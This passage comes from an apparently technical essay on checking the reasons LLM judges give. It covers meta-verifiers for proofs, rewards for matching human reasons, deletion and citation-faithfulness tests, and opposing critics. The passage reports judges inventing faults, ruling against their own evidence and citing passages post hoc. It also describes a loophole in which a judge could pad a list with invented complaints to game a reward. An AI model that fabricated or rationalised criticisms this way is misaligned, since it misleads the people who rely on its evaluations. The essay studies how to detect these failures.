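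The case for a second model is that reviewing an alleged fault is easier than finding one, and the researchers report that models also learn it from fewer examples. They relied on this to label new proofs automatically. The system generated several analyses of each proof. The meta-verifier then made several assessments of each analysis that alleged a fault, and the system kept the analysis if a majority confirmed it. If eight analyses all allege faults and each is assessed eight times, a single proof takes 72 model calls. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with the experts' judgements. Voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones, and *SummExecEdit* found that different models often misread the same passage in the same way.

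### The same idea on harder proofs

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts annotated 888 proofs written by models, marking the first fatal error and any smaller ones that a minor correction would fix. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compares a judge's analysis with the experts', which is easier than deciding from scratch whether a fault is real. It agreed with human assessments 96.7 per cent of the time.

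A judge can score much lower when its reasons are graded as well as its verdicts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 per cent with an analysis that matched the experts' well enough. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with an inadequate explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9 per cent, and 35.0 per cent with an adequate analysis. Its gap was small mainly because it accepted most of the invalid proofs. These figures are not rates of fabrication, because an inadequate analysis may have missed the important error rather than invented one.

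The researchers also categorised the cases in which GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof. In 94 of 95, it had been too strict, treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. GPT-5.5 was the strongest proof writer they tested, yet it often invented faults in real text this way.

They then trained a 35-billion-parameter judge with GRPO and measured the effect of each ingredient on 94 held-out proofs:

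| Training | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More annotated difficult proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accept only if eight passes agree | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

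Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Each row after the third adds its ingredient to the ones above.

Rewarding the reasons increased the share of invalid proofs that the judge rejected by 4.8 percentage points, which is fewer than five proofs even if all 94 had been invalid. The table also counts only verdicts, so it doesn't directly show whether the reasons improved. I put more weight on the fifth row. The annotated proofs were mostly faulty, and a judge trained on them rejected nearly half of the valid proofs. Adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' suggestions reversed this. The result supports including faultless responses in a judge's training data.

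Mathematics is a favourable case, because experts can usually agree on whether a step follows. They would agree less often about a complaint that a condolence letter sounds cold, and their inconsistent grades would make a meta-verifier trained on them less reliable.

### Comparing the critique with human reasons

If annotators have explained their preferences, a model can compare the judge's reasons with theirs. That is a simpler task than ruling on each complaint unaided. Wang and colleagues, who in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that verdict-only training made reasons worse, also trained judges on a reward for matching human reasons. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and a second model pairs them with the annotator's, each reason at most once. That limit stops one broad complaint from claiming credit for several specific ones. The reward is the average precision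 of the list:

```
AP = (sum of P@k over the ranks k that match) / (number of human reasons)
```

P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first and third match. P@1 is 1 and P@3 is 2/3, so AP is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth had matched instead, AP would be 0.16. The final reward is AP multiplied by V, so a wrong verdict gets a reward of zero. When trained with AP alone, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

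This time the judge gave more of the reasons that humans had given. The share rose by 12 points to 37 per cent on general tasks, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. One-sided praise, which verdict-only training had made common, fell to 0.05 per cent of the judge's reasons. The 14-billion-parameter judge's verdicts were also more accurate, at 86.7 per cent on RM-Bench and 79.1 per cent on JudgeBench, up from 83.6 and 70.0 per cent with verdict-only training. The larger judge reached 87.1 and 82.0 per cent.

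This reward doesn't penalise every fabricated complaint. A false complaint near the top of the list lowers P@k for every match below it, but one after the last match has no effect. The researchers fixed the number of reasons when they tested judges but not when they trained them, so a judge could add invented complaints at the bottom in case one matched. There is no sign of this in the reported results, and the fall in unsupported claims is some evidence against it, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

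The bigger obstacle is cost, since someone has to write the reasons. EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, stretches a small supply. Of its 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 came with human critiques and the rest only with a preferred response. From the human critiques, one model learned to write a checklist of points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e for the three counts, the critique's score is

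```
q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)
```

A critique that matches two points, misses one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the misstated point would raise the score to 4/6, or 0.67, so omitting a point is better than misstating it. The judge's reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for bad formatting. Training subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so λ keeps its effect when every verdict in a group is right.

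If every verdict in a group is wrong, the program shows the judge the checklist and the labels for one failed critique and lets it try again. The program withholds the right answer, so the judge can't simply switch its verdict to match. If the second attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one, which gives the judge a correct verdict in the group to learn from.

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two judges under four rewards:

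| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Average precision of reasons | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| Similarity to human critiques | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

The second row seems to contradict the gains reported for average precision, but the comparison is uneven. That reward works only where human reasons exist, and the judges trained on it saw 12,000 pairs instead of 60,000. For Gemma3-12B, removing q from the reward raised the share of right verdicts with an unreliable critique from 17.1 to 25.8 per cent, by GPT-5.5's count. So the checklist improves reasons as well as verdicts, though even with it about one right verdict in six has an unreliable critique.

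Whether EnGRICH penalises the marble complaint depends on the list of human reasons. If one of them praises the response for warning about marble, the complaint misstates that point and is penalised. If the only reason is that the response ignores the question about germs, the critique misses that point, but the marble complaint itself is not penalised. Both methods check the critique for the human's points, so they can miss an invented complaint about something else.

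### Removing or repairing the quoted passage

A third check, taken from research on citations, is whether the quotation affected the verdict. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, which the model used to produce the claim. When asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite any document that confirms it. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer didn't depend on it.

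Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measured dependence by deleting text. Let C be the source text, E the cited sentences and r the statement the model made. They compute two differences in log probability:

```
necessity   = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)
```

Necessity is large if the statement becomes unlikely without the cited sentences. Sufficiency is near or above zero if those sentences are enough by themselves. Suppose the model gives the statement a probability of 0.20 with the full text, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.16 with only the cited sentences. Necessity is then 2.30 and sufficiency is −0.22, so the reward is their sum, 2.08.

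The test needs no annotator or second model. Using this reward to choose the best of ten candidate citations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on those choices and then choosing again raised it to 79.1. Citing more text tends to raise the reward, so Chuang and colleagues capped the length of candidate citations. In training, they also padded the rejected citations with nearby sentences so that the model wouldn't learn simply to cite more.

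To use this on a judge, a developer would replace r with the verdict and E with the quoted passage. The judge has to write a fresh critique of the edited response, because its old one still contains the quotation. Critiques vary between runs, so the developer would need to run the judge several times on each version.

The marble complaint shows the main weakness of these tests. If the quoted sentence is deleted, the response opens with the warning about natural stone. If the judge then stops rejecting the response, the quotation did influence its verdict, but a misreading can influence a verdict as much as a fair reading. The sufficiency test is worse because it keeps only the quoted sentence. This removes the warning and makes the complaint more reasonable than it was against the full response, so a selective quotation can do better on this test than a fair one.

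Testing the criticism by repairing the passage has a similar problem. The judge also complains that the response is wrong about chlorine gas. A repair that follows this complaint would make the response call the mixture harmless. The judge, repeating its mistake, would then withdraw the objection, and the test would count the criticism as well founded. Someone who knows chemistry has to decide what the right repair is.

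The necessity test can also flag sound criticisms as unsupported. A response with three serious faults should still lose after one is removed, so the verdict may stay the same even when the criticism is sound. Deleting a sentence can also break the text around it, which gives the judge a new reason to object.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that an edit test can mislead without a control. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words from that answer to the summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary. The model cited the altered passage for 9 to 15 per cent of its claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent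 on a set based on web pages.

In another version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, but it cited the passage every time in the control, without the planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. A deletion test on a judge also needs a control, such as deleting an unquoted sentence of similar length.

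Three models trained with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful than the model they started from, in an experiment large enough to detect a change of about seven points. Rewarding a judge only for its verdict probably won't make its quotations reflect its reasons either. Checking that a quotation appears in the response doesn't help with this, because a planted quotation would also match.

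Legal reasoning is a closer parallel because the model cites an authority to support a verdict. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced the named statute or precedent with an unrelated one without changing the facts. Seven models had named the right authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their outputs. After the swap, the verdict changed in at most 21.7 per cent of cases on CaseHOLD, a set of questions about the holdings of court decisions, and in 30.0 to 76.7 per cent of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, since a model might reasonably reach the same verdict from the facts, but the verdict often did not depend on the citation.

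*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reverses the test by keeping the evidence fixed, changing a cue that shouldn't matter, and looking for changes in the judge's ranking or explanation. For example, a developer could tell the judge that a weaker model wrote the vinegar response. If the judge then found new passages to quote against it, those quotations would be justifying a conclusion that didn't come from the response.

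For the marble complaint, the most informative edit is to delete the warning rather than the quotation. If the judge makes the same complaint with and without the warning, it didn't take the warning into account. This test only works if someone has already found the warning.

### An opponent that quotes what the judge left out

An opposing critic could do that. It receives the response and the criticism, and quotes any passage that counts against the complaint. Here it would quote "Do not use it on marble or other natural stone", and the same string search would verify the quotation. A third party, either a model or a person, then reads both quotations and decides whether the criticism holds. This takes one call for the opponent and another for the ruling, and it suits long documents, where a reader might never reach the qualifying clause.

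Whoever makes the ruling can still get it wrong. Like GPT-5.6 Terra, two open-weight judges in Xu's experiment ruled against evidence they had listed themselves, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 of their one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims. A judge might pay more or less attention to an opponent's quotation than to evidence it listed itself, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The opponent can also quote selectively. If a response recommends mixing vinegar with bleach and elsewhere advises readers to "follow all safety instructions", an opponent could quote the second passage against a fair complaint about the first. The opponent also can't help much with the complaint that the mixture releases chlorine gas, because the response doesn't contain the fact needed to settle it. The debate experiments showed the same limit, with opponents helping most when the judge lacked access to the text.

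### Rewarding critiques that improve a revision

The last check measures whether the critique is useful, regardless of the verdict. One model writes the critique, another revises the response, and the critic receives a reward if the revision is better. Computing this reward by simply comparing the response's scores before and after revision gives the critic credit for improvements it didn't cause.

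Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured the problem. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same writing samples, which averaged 72.33 points, with different feedback:

| Feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different response | 0.55 |
| From a critic rewarded for good-looking critiques | 1.90 |
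| From a critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| From a critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

The reviser gained about a point without any critique. The paper's own reward, TAIScore, has a judge read the instruction, response, critique and revision together. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect improved. The critique of a different response also came from a critic trained with this reward, so the low gain from it suggests that the content of a critique matters and not just its style.

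The scores came from gpt-oss-120b. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the revisions, it chose the same best critique for 89.5 per cent of the prompts and agreed on 77.9 per cent of the paired comparisons that weren't ties. The agreement is fairly good, though both models could make the same mistake. Training also takes a lot of compute, because every critique needs its own revision and judgement.

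Rewarding a critique for improving the response could give the critic credit for a false accusation. A reviser who receives the marble complaint might move the warning into the first sentence, which would arguably make the response better. A sound critique can also fail to earn credit if the reviser can't carry it out. Kim and colleagues found that larger critics wrote critiques that scored better in isolation but led to little extra improvement, whereas larger revisers got more from the same critique. So I would use this reward for critiques meant to guide a writer, not to test whether criticism is honest.

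### What the string search still saves

All of these checks again depend on a judge that can be wrong. The support check adds a second judge, the comparison with human reasons needs a model to match them, and using an opponent requires someone to decide which side is right. Deletion needs no second judge, but it relies on the first to judge an edited text sensibly. Another model added to check the checker can also be wrong, and in both mathematics projects the chain of checks ended with experts grading examples by hand.

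The string search still reduces the second model's work. In the rice critique, three of the five quotations failed the search, so a support check would have had to read only the two complaints with verified quotations. The search also gives the position of each match, so the second model can go straight to the passage and the sentences around it. And the second model doesn't have to judge whether a quotation appears in its source, which models sometimes get wrong. GPT-5, for example, overlooked quotations that weren't on the cited page.

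How much this adds to a good model is a separate question. *ProofPatch* (2026) compared a model acting as judge with mechanical evidence in Lean, a language in which a program can check mathematical proofs. The task was to find formal statements that didn't match the informal mathematics they were meant to express. The judge found 87.2 per cent of the mismatches. Mechanical evidence revealed only 8.1 per cent, but objections based on it were usually correct. On graduate-level statements, 40 of the judge's 78 objections were correct, compared with seven of the eight based on mechanical evidence.

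When a stricter form of the mechanical evidence could overrule the judge, it changed seven of nearly 1,500 verdicts, five of them for the better. Searching for the quotations would probably improve a judge that already copies accurately about as little. But the search takes almost no compute, so the developer can run it on every critique and run the support check only on those that pass.
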